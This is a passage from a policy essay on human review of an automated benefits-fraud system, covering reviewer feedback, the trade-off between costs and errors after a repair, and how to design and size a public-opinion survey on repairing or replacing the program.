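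Reviewers also need feedback on how their decisions turned out. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the studies behind Vaccaro's results and found that only 10 of the 74 papers included a condition in which participants learned the right answers. Explanations of the AI's advice were associated with worse joint results when participants got no such feedback, and tended to be associated with better ones when they did. No study randomly assigned feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the pattern.

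Two studies are encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined call workers whose screening tool sometimes showed them wrong scores. They changed their decisions after the tool arrived but did not always follow it. These workers had done the job without the tool, and the study does not show whether newer staff would be as independent. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether debt claims met the legal requirements for a ruling against someone who had not answered the lawsuit. An AI assistant that pointed them to the relevant documents raised their accuracy by 6 per cent and cut their time by more than 25 per cent.

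An officer at the benefits agency should therefore read the payslips and decide before seeing the flag. The officer should also have the power to clear the claim, and should later learn whether the decision was right. The agency can measure how well this works by slipping copies of old claims with known errors into the queue. If officers catch few of the errors, the review protects the agency more than the claimants.

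Review also becomes less valuable after a repair. Suppose reviewers reverse 80 per cent of wrong suspensions but also 10 per cent of correct ones. While the four-weekly fault lasts, they spare 1,600 of the 2,000 honest households and release 300 of the 3,000 people who were hiding earnings. If the repair leaves only 100 wrong suspensions, they spare 80 honest households and still release the same 300 people. Review is then worth keeping only if a wrongful suspension does nearly four times as much harm as a missed fraud, before counting the officers' wages.

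A wrongful suspension may well do that much harm to a family facing eviction. But reviewers may also catch a smaller share of the errors that remain. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) found that stricter settings on face recognition software produced fewer false matches, but that these were harder for people to spot. If the share of errors the officers caught fell to 40 per cent, a wrongful suspension would have to do seven and a half times as much harm as a missed fraud.

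The public may be more open to this reasoning than its preference for human control suggests. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) ran a conjoint experiment on the processing of permit applications, reported in *Citizens’ acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in public services*. More human involvement made people more willing to accept AI, but cost and accuracy mattered more to them, according to the University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness*. An agency has a fair chance of persuading people if it can show that a repaired program makes fewer errors without routine review.

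### How to ask the public

To find out whether its own claimants would accept a response, the agency can run a vignette experiment that avoids the gaps in existing ones, such as the missing repair option. Every respondent reads about a local office that handles housing support for 1,250 households. In half the stories a program checks the claims, and in the other half an officer does. Everything else is the same:

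- The program or officer has done the job for ten years.
- Last year it, or the officer, mistook a second payday for a second job and wrongly suspended 50 claims, costing each household £600.
- The mistake will recur until someone corrects it.
- A correction takes two weeks and should cut wrong suspensions from 4 per cent of households a year to 1 per cent.
- Officers from a neighbouring office could take over, and would wrongly suspend 2 per cent.

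These details leave readers less to guess. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) found in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* that asking people to think about a scenario in the abstract did not stop them from guessing at what it left out. Stating background facts reduced this guessing only about those facts and closely related ones.

Describing a chance event that explains the difference between the versions worked more broadly, though it has its own problems. The agency's story could say that officials drew lots to decide which offices got a program. Dafoe and colleagues also recommend placebo questions, which ask about background facts that should not depend on the version. The survey might ask whether the office was short of staff before the draw. If people who read about the program say yes more often, they have inferred something from the word "program" that the agency did not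 intend, and part of the difference in their other answers may come from that.

Respondents then choose from matched lists.

| If a program made the error | If an officer made the error |
|---|---|
| Keep using it unchanged | Keep the officer in the job unchanged |
| Repair it while it stays in use | Retrain the officer, who stays in the job |
| Pause it until it passes a test, with other officers deciding | Take the officer off claims until they pass a test, with other officers deciding |
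| Replace it permanently with another program | Replace the officer permanently with another officer |
| Replace it permanently with an officer | Replace the officer permanently with a program |

The survey should state that an officer who loses this task moves to other work on the same pay, so that pity for the officer does not affect the answers. Whether anyone deserves discipline and what remedy the victims receive are separate questions. The survey should also state that all 50 households will get their arrears whichever option respondents choose, because someone who picks "replace" only because it seems the one way to take the victims seriously has not said much about the program.

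Asking people which options they would find unacceptable also helps. An agency can more easily maintain a response that is most people's second choice than one that 30 per cent prefer but half the claimants find unacceptable.

### How many people to ask

Suppose the agency wants to detect a gap between 50 per cent of people replacing the officer permanently and 60 per cent replacing the program. It wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap of that size, known as 80 per cent power, and a 5 per cent risk of finding a gap when none exists. The number of people needed in each group is

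n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. With shares of 0.5 and 0.6, this gives 7.84 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, or about 385 people per group and 770 in all.

The agency may also want to know whether the gap comes from what people assume about error rates. It can add two more groups, who read about the program or the officer without any error rates. Suppose 60 per cent of these people would replace the program and 50 per cent the officer, while among those who see the figures both shares are 50 per cent. The gap has shrunk from 10 points to zero. To detect this difference between two differences, the agency must allow for chance variation in all four groups:

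n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25) ÷ 0.01

That is about 780 people in each of the four groups, or 3,120 in all, roughly four times as many as the simpler survey. A survey with 385 people in each group could easily miss the effect, and the agency might wrongly conclude that the figures made no difference. Detecting a change of 5 points would take about 3,100 people per group.

These are numbers of usable answers, so if one household in four replies, the agency has to invite about 12,500 of its 50,000. The 2,000 households it harmed are too few for the larger survey. If 600 of them reply, comparing two groups of 300 would reliably reveal only gaps of about 11 points or more. The agency would do better to ask those households directly what they lost and what would help, by phone or in person as well as by letter, since people who have lost their homes are the least likely to return a form.

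*Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2021) reviews studies that give people facts and measure how their views change. It discusses the risk that respondents may give the answer they think the researcher wants. This is especially likely when the questionnaire comes from the agency that pays their rent, so an outside body should run the survey and hold the respondents' names.

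### When preferences rest on a mistake

People often overestimate or underestimate how accurate algorithms are. Rebitschek and colleagues compared their respondents' guesses with the published accuracy of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending. About 61 per cent thought such programs were more accurate than COMPAS is, and 25 per cent thought they were less accurate. For credit scoring, 46 per cent guessed too high and 33 per cent too low. Telling people how accurate a program is will therefore not always win support for it.

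There are strong reasons to defer to what people say they want, even if they have the figures wrong. They live with the decisions, and the agency has its own reasons for preferring the cheaper option. Some preferences also don't depend on error rates. A claimant who wants an officer to hear her appeal may want someone to listen to her, which a table of figures does not address. The official figures may also be wrong. Until somebody noticed the four-weekly fault, the agency would have recorded 2,000 wrongful suspensions as frauds caught, and a claimant who distrusted its published accuracy would have been right.

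The argument for informing people before asking what they want is that their preferences may rest on mistaken beliefs. Someone might reject a program because he believes officers make fewer mistakes. If the officers in fact make more, doing as he asks leads to more of the mistakes he wants to avoid. Sele and Chugunova note that their participants may not have known that human adjustments made the predictions worse, or may have thought the loss of accuracy worth accepting. Researchers can find out which only by asking people who know about the loss.

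Even a well-informed majority can want something unjust. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that a fair procedure for choosing norms does not guarantee good ones, since majorities have endorsed discrimination in the past. If most claimants approved of a program that wrongly suspended members of one ethnic minority, their approval would not make it lawful or fair to the people it suspended.

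A line in a questionnaire is not enough to inform people properly. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that understanding other people's views and revising one's own is inherently slow, and that hurrying it defeats the purpose. An agency cannot wait for this process once payments have stopped, but before launch it can convene a panel of claimants, show them how often officers and the program make errors, and give them several weeks to debate thresholds and fallbacks.

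The agency should inform people first, because it can do so without overriding them. It can then give their answers different weight depending on the question. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) proposes treating AI-generated summaries of public opinion as compasses that show possible directions rather than fixed points that dictate one course. This approach suits a survey about whether to repair or replace a program, because the agency knows more than respondents about what will work. The households' answers should usually decide questions about remedies, since they know more than the agency about what they lost.

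If informed claimants still want an officer to hear their appeals, even though it takes a week longer, the agency should provide one. If they want officers to recheck every suspension because they believe officers rarely miss errors, the agency should show them how many planted errors officers caught, then ask again.
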